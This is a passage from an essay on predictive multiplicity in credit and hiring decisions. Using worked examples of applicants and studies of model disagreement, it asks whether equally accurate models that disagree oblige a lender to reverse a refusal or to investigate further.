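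They give a similar answer to the demand that lenders treat like cases alike. People are alike only with respect to some purpose. If a model refuses Ana but approves someone equally likely to repay, it is performing less well than it could, so the objection is again that the lender is inefficient.

On this definition, Ana has a weaker complaint than someone refused by a bad model. Her lender has no better model available, so it hasn't even been inefficient. Creel and Hellman similarly say that a firm choosing among equally good models does as well as it can by its own standards, although it has no self-interested reason to pick one over the others.

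This doesn't refute Freiesleben and colleagues. Creel and Hellman could agree that proof of a true probability above the threshold would give Ana's lender a reason to approve her. They would deny only that the lender wrongs her if it ignores that reason. The difference matters when the lender isn't persuaded, because it may choose to act against its own interests but must still respect Ana's rights.

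Creel and Hellman make exceptions for broken promises and for forbidden grounds such as race. Refusing someone because of race wrongs that person even when it is profitable, which is a good reason to think that inefficiency is not the problem in such cases.

### Thresholds, loan officers and the freedom to refuse

Every threshold separates people who are nearly identical. With a threshold of 0.70, the lender approves an applicant at 0.701 and refuses one at 0.699, although its expected results from the two loans differ by only 0.02. Hardly anyone would say that the second applicant must therefore get a loan, since the lender has to set the threshold somewhere.

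This reply is good for Ben, who is a marginal applicant whichever model the lender uses, but poor for Ana, whom the lender rejected because of a random seed and a resample, not because she was slightly riskier than someone it approved. The lender can explain why it set its threshold at 0.70, where it breaks even, but not why it used one seed rather than another. Training any single model requires choosing a seed, but the lender could have averaged many models.

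Loan officers also disagree with one another. Before banks had models, Ana's application might have gone to a strict officer or a lenient one. Creel and Hellman imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces, and they see nothing wrong with this unless some other right is at stake. If people accepted that their result depended on which officer they got, it is hard to see why they should object to its depending on a random seed.

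Human decision-makers are inconsistent too, but organisations adopted formal rules and procedures partly to reduce that inconsistency, and consistency is one of the main promised benefits of automated systems. Disagreement is also much easier to detect between models than between people. A bank can't ask 100 officers to read every application, but it can retrain a small model 100 times, so it has less excuse for not knowing that the models disagree.

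An applicant refused by a strict officer could try another branch. If the bank uses one model everywhere, every branch will give her the same answer. This difference between officers and models depends on how widely the model is used.

The remaining argument is that a private lender generally owes nobody a loan. This defeats the claim that Ana must get one because some model would approve her. But a company that is free to withhold a benefit can still have duties about how it decides, as the ban on racial discrimination in lending shows.

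Black and colleagues think American credit law contains a broader duty of this kind. Judging by the legislative record, Congress designed the Fair Credit Reporting Act to protect consumers from "inaccurate or arbitrary information" in credit reports. Lenders must also give reasons for a refusal, partly in the hope that this will make them less arbitrary. These duties apply even if the applicant could easily borrow elsewhere, so Black and colleagues take them as evidence against Creel and Hellman.

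Creel and Hellman explain the duty to give reasons differently. They say it helps to expose forbidden grounds, lets people correct wrong data and tells them what to change before they apply again. None of these purposes requires a general right against arbitrary decisions. Black and colleagues also concede that these laws require a lender to explain its decision but not to justify its method, unless the method disproportionately harms a protected group. Ana would get her reasons but not the loan under either account.

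### A choice that nobody considered

Black and colleagues have a better reply, which concerns how the lender chose its model. They call a selection random if someone deliberately left it to chance, and arbitrary if nobody considered it, perhaps because nobody knew there was a choice to make. An official who draws lots for public housing among equally needy families makes a random selection, and may have good reasons for it. A developer who accepts the software's default seed and deploys whatever model it produces makes an arbitrary one.

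Creel and Hellman use the word to ask how well a model serves the lender, whereas Black and colleagues use it to ask whether the lender thought about what it was doing. Ana's lender could have an excellent model and still have chosen it carelessly.

But if the lender had thought about which seed to use, decided to pick one at random and drawn the same seed, it would still have refused Ana. The lender's carelessness gives her grounds to demand that it think about its choice and explain it, but it could do both and still refuse her the loan.

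In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) examine what people lose when equally good models behave differently. They trained small neural networks on 2,779 records of job applicants to Canadian companies and compared sets of 20 models with similar performance. Changing only the random seeds, as researchers often do, understated the disagreement between models, which was greater when they also changed the features and training settings. Disagreement also rose when they required the models to be similar in fairness as well as accuracy, even though this made the criteria for inclusion stricter.

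The models differed in more than their predictions. Ganesh and colleagues added noise to people's inputs to see whether the predictions changed, and ran an attack designed to detect whether a person's record was in the training data. For some people, the results depended on the model tested. An employer's choice of model can therefore affect the privacy of someone in the training data, even if the model is never used to make a decision about them.

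They also describe a harm that builds up over time. An employer tells a rejected candidate that more experience would help. By the time the candidate has it and reapplies, the employer has updated its model, and the new one favours people with another degree. The same could happen to Ana if her lender told her to pay off a credit card and then retrained its model.

That would be unfair to her, but her complaint would be much closer to one about a broken promise than to a claim on the more favourable model. Kim, Creel and Hellman all accept that relying on what a decision-maker announced can matter. If Ana paid off the card because of the lender's advice, her complaint would be just as strong if all 100 models had agreed on the first refusal.

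In Ganesh and colleagues' data, the models' predictions were less stable for people perceived as women than for people perceived as men, although the women's privacy results were more stable. They argue that if a hiring model is less stable for a protected group, Canadian courts should treat this as discrimination unless the employer can justify it. The courts' test, from the 2012 case *Moore*, is whether a person has a protected characteristic and has suffered an adverse impact in which that characteristic was a factor. Even if two groups had the same average chance of success, members of the group with less stable predictions would find it harder to judge which jobs to apply for and how to improve their chances, which Ganesh and colleagues count as an adverse impact.

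The argument rests on a hypothetical case, and it has an awkward consequence. Carla can predict her result perfectly because all 100 models refuse her, so a group of people like her would look better on this measure than a group of people like Ana. Instability can be a burden, but a court would also have to consider how often the models refuse each group.

### When a public body decides

The argument that a lender owes nobody a loan doesn't apply to most public bodies. If the law grants a disability benefit to everyone who meets certain conditions, the agency owes it to each of them. An applicant still has no claim to a particular model, but she is entitled to the right answer, even though disagreement among the models can't show which answer is right.

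Black and colleagues point out that governments have a special legal duty to decide consistently. They suggest that a public body use the majority vote of its models. They suggest that each private lender instead choose its own model at random, because if every lender used the same majority vote, they would all refuse the same people.

A public body is also often the only place to apply. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of immigration, where a country deliberately has a single decision-maker. Creel and Hellman defend arbitrary decisions partly by assuming that each is isolated, so a person refused in one place can apply in another. Someone refused by an immigration authority can't, so Creel and Hellman's defence of private lenders doesn't extend to the authority.

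### Refusal by every lender

Creel and Hellman think arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when the same system shuts a person out across a whole sector. Refusal by one lender is a setback, but refusal by every lender can keep someone from buying a home or starting a business, and harm on that scale needs a justification. There is none when a model excludes people for no good reason. They argue that there may be none even when the model is accurate, because its accuracy mainly serves the lenders' profits.

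This can happen even if lenders do not all buy the same model, because models that separate companies train on similar data can make the same mistakes. Creel and Hellman give the example of medical models, whose developers have drawn patient data disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York.

Their argument helps Carla more than Ana. If other lenders have records like those of Carla's lender, they will probably refuse her too. The split among models in Ana's case suggests that she might do better elsewhere. Suppose ten lenders each have a 60 percent chance of using a model that refuses her. If they choose their models independently, the chance that all ten refuse her is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If they all use the same model, that chance is 60 percent. Black and colleagues observe that disagreement among models makes one lender's refusal look arbitrary but also protects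 people from being refused by every lender.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared models exclude more people. If two firms with one job each use the same ranking of three candidates, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first passed over. One candidate is left without a job, as would happen if the firms used different rankings. When the number of jobs is fixed, sharing a model changes who misses out but not how many people do.

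They acknowledge that this fails if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because using different models would then increase the number of jobs and so the number of people hired. They consider such hiring unrealistic, but it is close to how lending works, at least while lenders have money to lend, so their reply to Creel and Hellman is much weaker for loans than for jobs.

Still, some of the extra loans would be bad ones. With ten independent lenders, Ana would almost certainly get a loan whether her true probability was 0.89 or 0.54. At 0.54, the lender that approved her would have an expected loss of 1.6. Variety among lenders therefore helps people who were rightly refused elsewhere as well as those who were wrongly refused, and lenders that noticed the losses might raise their thresholds.

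Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the worry that shared models prevent learning. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each picking whichever had the better record so far. When everyone shared the same information, an unlucky early run could lead everyone to abandon the better option permanently. Separate groups that didn't share their results were collectively more likely to find out which option was better. Similarly, lenders that all refused people like Ana would never learn whether such people repay. If the lenders' models differ, some will lend to them and find out.

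*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how often organisations share models. It reports that over 60 percent of the Fortune 100 used one hiring vendor, HireVue, as of May 2023. The study itself uses data from another vendor, pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend them or not. The study counts applicants who weren't recommended as rejected, because employers would probably reject them.

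Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one employer used, linking 142 pairs of employers, but very few applicants were assessed by the same model twice. More often, an applicant was assessed by different models from the same vendor, pymetrics, using the same game results, which pymetrics reused for 330 days.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were rejected from all four. As a rough comparison, the models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average, so if the four decisions were independent, about 3 percent of people would be rejected from all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected from all ten. This is also more than chance would predict, but only 522 people in the data made exactly ten applications, so that is about 21 people. About 84 percent of applicants applied only once.

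Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to the shared vendor. They compare it with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every company as often as they would be if the companies decided independently.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the earlier researchers designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little difference in quality to agree about. Real applicants differ, and even employers using separate methods would tend to reject the weaker ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality and acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection. Some of the excess may come from the vendor's shared errors, and some from accurate judgements that several employers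 would have made anyway.

They also tested what would happen if people applied more widely. They ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models and found that every applicant was acceptable to at least 52 of them. When they limited the simulation to positions a person might plausibly apply for, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Some people would therefore have had to apply far more often than they did to avoid being rejected everywhere.

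There is less evidence about lenders. Black and colleagues mention that shared credit scores and common vendors could make lenders' decisions converge, but the large gaps between credit bureaus' scores for the same consumers suggest that the convergence is incomplete. Those gaps are in scores rather than lending decisions, though. To measure convergence in decisions, a study like Bommasani and colleagues' would have to follow the same borrowers from one lender to the next.

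If such a study found that people like Ana were refused everywhere, Creel and Hellman would say that the wrong lay in the combined effect of many lenders' choices, and their remedies address that effect. They want governments to break up dominant vendors, and they want firms to add some randomness to their decisions. Either remedy might get Ana a loan from some lender, but neither gives her a right to have this particular lender reverse its refusal.

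## The case for a closer look in proportion to the harm

Ana's lender might owe her more than the output of one randomly seeded model, even if it doesn't owe her a loan. One view, which falls between reversing the refusal and leaving it alone, is that uncertainty obliges the lender to find out more, or to hold back, before it does something that could hurt her. The lender would have to show that it had taken care in proportion to the harm a wrong refusal could do her, and Ana wouldn't have to prove the refusal wrong.

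Cen and Raghavan defend a version of this view, which they call the right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. An exception is a person the rule doesn't suit. Every rule has some, and the lender can't know who they are, because if it did it would correct the rule for them. Accuracy is an average, so a model that is right about 95 percent of applicants may still be a poor one to use on Ana. Cen and Raghavan therefore think a decision-maker shouldn't presume that its rule suits the person it is judging.

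They ask the decision-maker to consider three factors. Harm is how badly the decision could hurt the person. Individualisation is how much relevant information the rule uses, including whether the training data contain enough people like this one. Uncertainty is the doubt that remains, both epistemic and aleatoric. The greater the harm, the more individualisation and certainty the decision-maker needs. A cursory look is enough when little is at stake, but when the harm is high, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception to the rule and inflict the harm only once it is confident that they aren't.

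Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of confining a newborn for life because a model predicts the child will commit murder. Even a model that used every fact available at birth could not justify this. They also draw on *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender's character, record and circumstances. The Court objected to imposing the sentence automatically, even where a judge might have chosen the same sentence after considering the case.

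### A breach without a mistake

A decision-maker can breach this right even if nobody shows its decision was wrong. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that makes recommendations by flipping a coin. Some will be correct, but a court still shouldn't use the coin to sentence people. Conversely, a careful decision-maker will sometimes make mistakes without breaching anyone's right.

Ana's refusal is partly like the coin, because she would have had a 40 percent chance of approval if the lender had drawn a different seed and resample. The comparison is a little unfair to the lender, since its models use her records and may give the same result for nearly everyone else. She still has a narrower complaint, that the lender relied on a single model when her result depended on the luck of training, and never checked whether it did.

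Freiesleben and colleagues' theorem about split models fits this complaint better than it fits a demand for reversal, because both the theorem and the right that Cen and Raghavan propose are about the lender's process.

If a court discovered that a judge had sentenced someone by flipping a coin, it would order a new sentencing rather than impose the sentence the other side of the coin stood for. By the same reasoning, Ana would be entitled to a proper decision, which might be another refusal.

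Carla does much better under this view than under a rule that reverses refusals when models disagree. Cen and Raghavan describe several ways exceptions arise. The records may contain too few similar people, the model may be too simple, conditions may have changed since training, or the form may leave out an important fact. Carla's lender would look at her case again if it checked whether it had enough records of people like her, but not if it checked only whether its models disagreed.

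Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure for enforcing the right, based on American employment discrimination law. Ana would first have to show that the lender had failed to assess the harm, to justify how individualised its model was, or to account properly for uncertainty. The lender could answer that doing better would have required significant resources or harmed other people disproportionately. Ana could then win by proposing a better procedure that avoids those problems.

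She could propose that the lender train 100 models instead of one and look again at any applicant for whom their forecasts differ widely, at least if the lender's model is small. But winning would only establish that the lender should have used this procedure, and her application would still have to go through it.

### How much evidence should open a review

The philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote distinguish the triggering standard from the overturning standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision-maker revoke its decision. They use "revoke" broadly, to cover reversing the decision, reviewing it, correcting it or running the procedure again.

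They adopt the triggering standard, under which the evidence has to show "a serious possibility of error" to start a review. They also say that information about a model's uncertainty can help someone argue for overturning a decision, even though it isn't really an explanation. Under their standard, however, it only has to get the person a review.

A model's general error rate can't by itself make the possibility of error serious, or everyone assessed by a 95 percent accurate model would qualify. Yaojun, the vegan with thalassemia, has a reason specific to him to suspect an error. Ana's reason concerns the models rather than her health or finances, but it is also specific to her case, because models tend to disagree about people they are more likely to get wrong. She and Ben, who has the same vote share, both seem to meet the standard.

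Reviews cost money, and Huang and Grote point out some less obvious drawbacks. People who learn how a model works can adjust their applications to suit it, and privileged people may be best placed to do so. Disclosure may also expose business secrets. Huang and Grote would let people query the model a limited number of times, with help in choosing the queries from a case worker, who has to be paid. They leave open how far these drawbacks are tolerable. If a lender can afford to review only some of its refusals, it needs a way to choose between people like Ana and people like Ben.

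### A lender that looks only at the average

The usual theory of rational choice is discouraging at first, because it implies that the spread of the forecasts doesn't matter. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) sets out the standard method. A decision-maker starts with its possible actions and the loss or gain from each, averages over its beliefs about what will happen, and picks the action with the best expected result. If it has several models, it can average their forecasts to get one set of beliefs.

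Ana's and Ben's lender gains 3 on a repaid loan and loses 7 on a default. Using the vote shares as weights, its expected result from lending is

Ana: 0.4 × 1.9 + 0.6 × (−1.6) = −0.20

Ben: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.20

Both figures equal 10 × 0.68 − 7, the result at the average forecast, because the lender's expected result rises in a straight line with the probability of repayment. Averaging the forecasts therefore gives the same answer as averaging the results, and the lender refuses both applicants. It would make the same choice even if Ana's forecasts ran from 0 to 1, as long as they averaged 0.68.

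A lender that has to decide immediately can't do better than this by its own standards. But it can usually find out more first, and then the spread matters a lot.

### What it is worth to find out

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines the value of information as the difference between a rational decision-maker's expected loss without the information and its expected loss with it. Ana's lender currently refuses her and gets nothing. If it could learn which group of models was right, it would lend to her when the 40 were right and refuse her otherwise. The information is worth

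Ana: 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.76

Ben: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

If an hour of a loan officer's time costs 0.30 on the same scale, and an hour is enough to settle the matter, the lender should spend it on Ana and not on Ben.

Inquiries seldom settle matters completely, so these figures are upper limits. Suppose the officer identifies the right group of models 80 percent of the time. For Ana, the officer would give a correct favourable report with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and a mistaken one with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The inquiry is then worth 0.32 × 1.9 − 0.12 × 1.6, or about 0.42. The same calculation for Ben gives a slightly negative value. Even after a favourable report, his probability of repaying would be just under 0.70, so the lender would still refuse him and the money spent on the inquiry would be wasted.

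| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of lending now | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Value of learning which models are right | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Value of a report that is right 80% of the time | 0.42 | 0 |

These calculations treat vote shares as probabilities, which is doubtful. If the true chance that the 40 models are right is only 2 percent, close to the figure obtained by assuming independent votes, learning the answer is worth 0.04 for Ana and the officer shouldn't seek it. The ratio between Ana's amount and Ben's is more robust than the amounts themselves. Learning which models are right is worth 19 times as much for Ana as for Ben (1.9 against 0.1), as long as the probability is the same for both and the lender would refuse both at that probability.

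The calculation also applies to people the lender approves. If 60 models score an applicant at 0.89 and 40 at 0.54, the average is 0.75 and the lender approves the loan. But the lender could save 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 by finding out when the 40 are right, so it has nearly as much reason to review this approval as to review Ana's refusal. A lender concerned only with profit would review both, and some approved applicants would then lose loans they expected to get.

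Carla's case shows a more serious limitation. All 100 models put her probability at 0.60, and because they agree, the lender calculates that learning more is worth nothing. Her actual probability is 0.85, and the lender is giving up an expected gain of 1.5. Bickford Smith and colleagues explain that estimating the value of new data usually requires using a model to guess what the data will be, so the estimate can be no better than the guess. They warn that a model's uncertainty alone does not reliably show whether the model can be trusted, and they want people to check models against something external. For Carla's lender, that would mean the repayment records of people like her.

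### New facts about Ben

A closer look at Ben's case may still be worthwhile. The 0.04 is only the value of learning which of the lender's existing forecasts is right. A loan officer who asked for his bank statements would be looking for facts that none of the models had used.

Suppose bank statements would divide people like Ben into two equal groups, one with a 0.88 probability of repaying and the other with 0.48, so that the average is still 0.68. The lender would approve the first group, with an expected gain of 1.8 per loan, so the statements are worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.90. That is more than the value of settling the disagreement about Ana, and it would still be true if all 100 models agreed that Ben's probability was exactly 0.68.

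So the banks that send applicants near the cut-off to a loan officer may be acting sensibly. New facts are worth seeking in close calls, because a modest change in the forecast can change the decision. But reviewing only close calls would be a mistake, since that leaves out Ana.

More information can also leave the lender more uncertain. Young proves this with an example that amounts to tossing two coins. Seeing the first coin doesn't help someone predict the second. But once they know whether the coins match, seeing the first would let them predict the second with certainty, so there is now something useful they don't know. Similarly, a loan officer might discover that Ana's ability to repay depends on whether her employer wins a contract, and have no way to find out whether it will. The review should be judged by whether it could have led to a better decision, not by whether it made the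 models agree.

### Counting what the applicant loses

The calculation so far includes only the lender's money, but Cen and Raghavan's right depends on harm to the applicant. Suppose either applicant would lose 2 from an unwarranted refusal, and the lender must count that loss when it decides whether to investigate. Learning which models are right is now worth 0.4 × (1.9 + 2) = 1.56 for Ana and 0.4 × (0.1 + 2) = 0.84 for Ben. Both values exceed the 0.30 cost of an officer who always finds the answer, so both applicants should get a review.

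Ben is a marginal applicant to the lender, but if a refusal means he loses his house, the harm to him is no smaller because the lender had little to gain from the loan. The greater the harm, the less the spread of the forecasts should affect who gets a closer look.

A critic could ask why the lender should count the applicant's loss when deciding whether to investigate but not when deciding whether to lend. If it counted the loss in both decisions, refusing either applicant without an inquiry would have an expected cost of 0.4 × 2 = 0.80, compared with 0.20 for lending, so it would approve both without investigating. I think there's a reasonable answer to this objection.

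A duty to investigate takes up a loan officer's time, while a duty to weigh the applicant's loss in the decision would make the lender issue loans on which it expects to lose money. Because the first duty is a smaller burden, a legislature could sensibly impose it without the second.

A rule requiring care in proportion to harm would still have to specify how much care a given harm calls for. Cen and Raghavan leave the measurement of harm to others, and point to existing legal tests such as whether a decision has "significant effects". The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) advises gathering more information when a decision is important or hard to undo, and less when it is easy to change. If Ana can reapply next month, a quick check may be enough. If she will lose the house she is trying to buy, the lender should do more, but it also has to finish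 before the seller finds another buyer.

### Aversion to unknown odds

Some people think the spread of forecasts should matter even when no one can investigate. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns of red and black balls, one with equal numbers of each and the other with an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with known odds, whichever colour they have to bet on. Ben's case resembles the urn with known odds, and Ana's resembles the other.

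However, this aversion would normally make a lender less willing to lend to Ana. A cautious lender that judged each loan by its worst forecast would expect to lose 1.6 on her and 0.4 on Ben.

A different rule for unknown odds, minimax regret, gives the opposite result. Under this rule, the lender picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. If the lender refuses Ana, it could miss an expected gain of 1.9, and if it lends to her, it could lose 1.6, so it should lend. For Ben the figures are 0.1 and 0.4, so it should refuse. Ana would want the two cases separated this way, but the rule ignores how many models favour each action. She would get the loan even if only one model put her at 0.89 and the other 99 put her at 0.54. That brings back the problem that nearly every applicant can find some model in their favour.

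Scholars also disagree about whether aversion to unknown odds is rational. Expected utility theory averages over outcomes, as the lender did above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing view but lists imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that people averse to unknown odds can end up caring about sunk costs or avoiding information. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally when the odds are unknown.

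Whoever is right, a theory under which a rational lender might refuse free information is an awkward basis for a duty to investigate. A lender that maximises expected profit, by contrast, never expects to lose from free information, because it can always ignore it.

### A burden of proof on whoever does the harm

Cen and Raghavan give a moral reason for caution that doesn't depend on how people feel about betting on unknown odds. At present, they say, a person who challenges a model has to argue against its average accuracy, which usually favours the decision-maker. They would require a decision-maker to show, before it does someone serious harm, that its model is good enough for that person.

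A presumption against harm works best when one option is clearly the harmful one, as when a judge can jail a defendant or release them. It is less useful for loans. If the lender refuses Ana, she might miss out on a house, but if her probability of repaying is 0.54, then 46 out of 100 borrowers like her would default, and some of them would lose their houses. The lender can't use the presumption to decide which of these harms to risk.

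Cen and Raghavan also include aleatoric uncertainty, which causes another difficulty. Consider an applicant whose probability of repaying, given the recorded features, is known to be exactly 0.50. The lender could hardly be less certain whether he will repay, so if a refusal would harm him badly, the presumption seems to favour lending. Yet the lender would lose 2 on average, and improving the model would not change that. It may well be right to release a defendant who is as likely as not to turn up for trial, but in lending the threshold already accounts for the chance of default. The case for a closer look at the model therefore has to rest on epistemic uncertainty.

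Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, in *Proceed with Caution*, reach a similar position out of concern about structural injustice. They think a loan officer is negligent if they base a belief about how to treat an applicant solely on a model's output, even if the belief is right. An officer who is unsure how far injustice has disadvantaged an applicant should suspend belief, gather more information and, in the meantime, follow a general rule of giving such applicants the benefit of the doubt.

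One objection is that the officer would never finish deliberating. Another is that leaving an application undecided is itself a decision, and often a bad one for the applicant. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that large-scale injustice is worse than inefficiency, and that a person can suspend belief and still act. A lender could approve more applicants from disadvantaged groups, or treat its refusals as easy to revise.

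Their first reply doesn't help Ana much if her models disagree only because of random seeds and resamples, which don't tend to favour the privileged. It could help Carla if her lender has few records of people like her because it unjustly refused them in the past, since its confidence in refusing her would then result from that injustice.

They also suggest that the officer consider options besides approval and refusal, such as different rates or conditions. For example, if the lender earned 3.3 on a repaid loan instead of 3, it would break even at a repayment probability of about 0.68 and could lend to both Ana and Ben without settling which models were right. But a more expensive loan is harder to repay, so their probabilities might fall. A smaller loan would avoid that problem and limit what the lender could lose.

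### The claim to be treated as an individual

Ana might also say that the lender should have treated her as an individual. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen quote and criticise the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's influential account of what this means. He holds that you treat someone as an individual if you base your treatment of them on all the relevant information "reasonably available" to you, statistical or not.

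This gives Ana a decent argument. The range of her forecasts is relevant because it affects whether the lender should investigate further, and a lender with a small model can find it with little effort. A lender that never checks the range has ignored readily available information about her case. But if it checks, investigates as far as is reasonable and still refuses her, it has met the standard.

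Using more information about a person can also make the models disagree more. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a medical model that bases its predictions on similar past patients, where each added feature reduces the number of patients who count as similar. In lending, if 20,000 past borrowers match an applicant on a few broad features, and the lender adds ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the group, about 20 borrowers would be left. The forecast would be more specific to the applicant but based on much less evidence.

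Benjamin Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen's account turns a particular way of wronging people into a general duty to be careful with evidence, and Munch and Knudsen agree. This may not trouble Ana, who wants the lender to be careful whether or not carelessness counts as a special kind of wrong. But it does mean that calling her an individual adds little to the earlier argument for gathering information when the stakes justify it. Beeghly raises a related doubt in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, arguing that explaining wrongful stereotyping as a failure to treat people as individuals either misses some cases or doesn't adequately explain why they are wrong.

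For Eidelson, treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy, including their capacity to act differently from their associates or their own past. Munch and Knudsen prefer to speak of agency, which includes a person's beliefs, desires and intentions. On either account, the difference between 0.89 and 0.54 is irrelevant, because both forecasts come from what other borrowers did. Ana could ask for a chance to explain her plans to someone who will take them into account, but so could Carla, and so could an applicant whom every model correctly scores at 0.10.

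## How often equally good models disagree, and which rival models count

A duty to look more closely at applicants like Ana would be a small burden on a lender if its models disagreed about one applicant in a hundred, but a large one if they disagreed about half. Published rates of disagreement range from a few percent of people to nearly everyone. Some of that variation comes from the data, but much of it comes from how researchers measure disagreement and which models they count as rivals.

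### Four measures of disagreement

Suppose a lender has deployed model A and has three equally good rivals, B, C and D. Its threshold is 0.70, and five people apply.

| Applicant | A (deployed) | B | C | D | Models that approve | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 4 of 4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1 of 4 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 1 of 4 | 0.35 |
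| 4 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 3 of 4 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0 of 4 | 0.10 |

Ambiguity is the fraction of people whose decision at least one rival would change:

ambiguity = (people whose decision some rival changes) / n

where n is the number of people. B would approve applicant 2, C would approve applicant 3 and D would refuse applicant 4, so ambiguity is 3/5, or 60 percent.

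Discrepancy is the largest fraction of decisions that would change if the lender switched to any single rival:

discrepancy = maximum over rivals of (people whose decision that rival changes) / n

Each rival changes one decision, so discrepancy is only 20 percent. Marx, Calmon and Ustun defined both measures for yes-or-no predictions in a 2020 paper. Watson-Daniels and colleagues adapted them to probability forecasts, counting a change only when the forecast moves by at least a set amount, such as 20 percentage points.

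The range for one person is the highest forecast minus the lowest. It differs between applicants 2 and 3, although one model in four would approve each of them.

Self-consistency, the chance that two models drawn at random agree about a person, depends only on the votes. If a out of K models approve,

self-consistency = [a(a − 1) + (K − a)(K − a − 1)] / [K(K − 1)]

This gives 50 percent for applicants 2, 3 and 4 and 100 percent for the other two, for an average of 70 percent.

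So the lender could truthfully report that 60 percent of its decisions are open to dispute, that switching models would change at most 20 percent of them, or that its models agree 70 percent of the time. The terminology adds to the confusion. Banerjee and colleagues define "discrepancy" for a single person as the fraction of models that contradict a reference model.

Another defect of ambiguity is that it grows with the number of rival models sampled, even though each person's situation stays the same. If only 1 percent of the lender's possible models would treat someone differently, a sample of 20 models has an 18 percent chance of including one of them, a sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance, and a sample of 500 will almost certainly include one.

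In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) deal with this by counting only the people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level. They define a person's conflict ratio as the smaller of the two vote shares, the same quantity that appears in Freiesleben and colleagues' theorem. In the table, three applicants have a ratio above 0.20 and none has a ratio above 0.30.

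### What the measurements show

Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy for logistic regressions. They counted a model as a rival if its performance was within 1 percent of the best model's, and a forecast as conflicting if it changed by at least 20 points.

| Prediction | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
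| Apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |

In the apnea study, nearly every patient had some rival model that would move their forecast by 20 points, but no single rival did this to more than about one patient in 80. The figures differ so much because the researchers searched for rivals separately for each patient. They trained models under a constraint that pushed that patient's forecast up or down to a chosen level, then checked whether the models still performed well enough. High ambiguity therefore means that a rival can be tailored to nearly every patient, but it doesn't mean that a developer would be likely to come across one.

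Frohnapfel and colleagues have more recent figures for a dataset of 6,907 defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They compared 500 decision trees from ordinary training with a complete list of more than 2 million small trees that scored within 0.05 of the best one. Ambiguity, the share of defendants on whom at least two models disagree, was about 48 percent for the 500 trees and 52 percent for the full list. The small difference is encouraging for anyone who has to use a sample because they can't list every rival model.

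In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They built simple scoring systems from records of about 17,500 releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 of their final models performed within 1 percent of the best on the training data. On average, two of these models gave the same prediction for 91 percent of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent.

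Together, these two figures imply that the models agreed about 70 percent of the time on the remaining people, a typical split of about 82 to 18. Near-even splits like Ana's would be a minority even among disputed cases.

Singh and Castillo also worked out how bad the disagreement could have been. Two models that answer yes or no disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other wrong. Disagreement is therefore greatest when the models spread their errors evenly over everyone, and if a large set of models has an average error rate of L, the average agreement can't fall below about

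1 − 2L(1 − L)

Their basic scoring system was wrong about 35 percent of the people in the test, and at that error rate the formula allows agreement as low as 54 percent. The models actually agreed far more often because they mostly made the same mistakes. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* describes error as the "space" for disagreement, and the formula measures that space. Models that are right 90 percent of the time must agree at least 82 percent of the time on average, though they may agree less often about a particular applicant.

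Singh and Castillo measured how far each person's scores were from the threshold, averaged over the models, and found that the models in Catalonia disagreed mostly about people with small distances. By a similar measure, Ben's forecasts are on average 0.03 from his lender's threshold and Ana's are 0.17. The disputed cases in the Catalan prisons therefore seem to include many like Ben's and few like Ana's. If lenders' data look similar, cases like Ana's would be rare enough for a lender to investigate every one it found.

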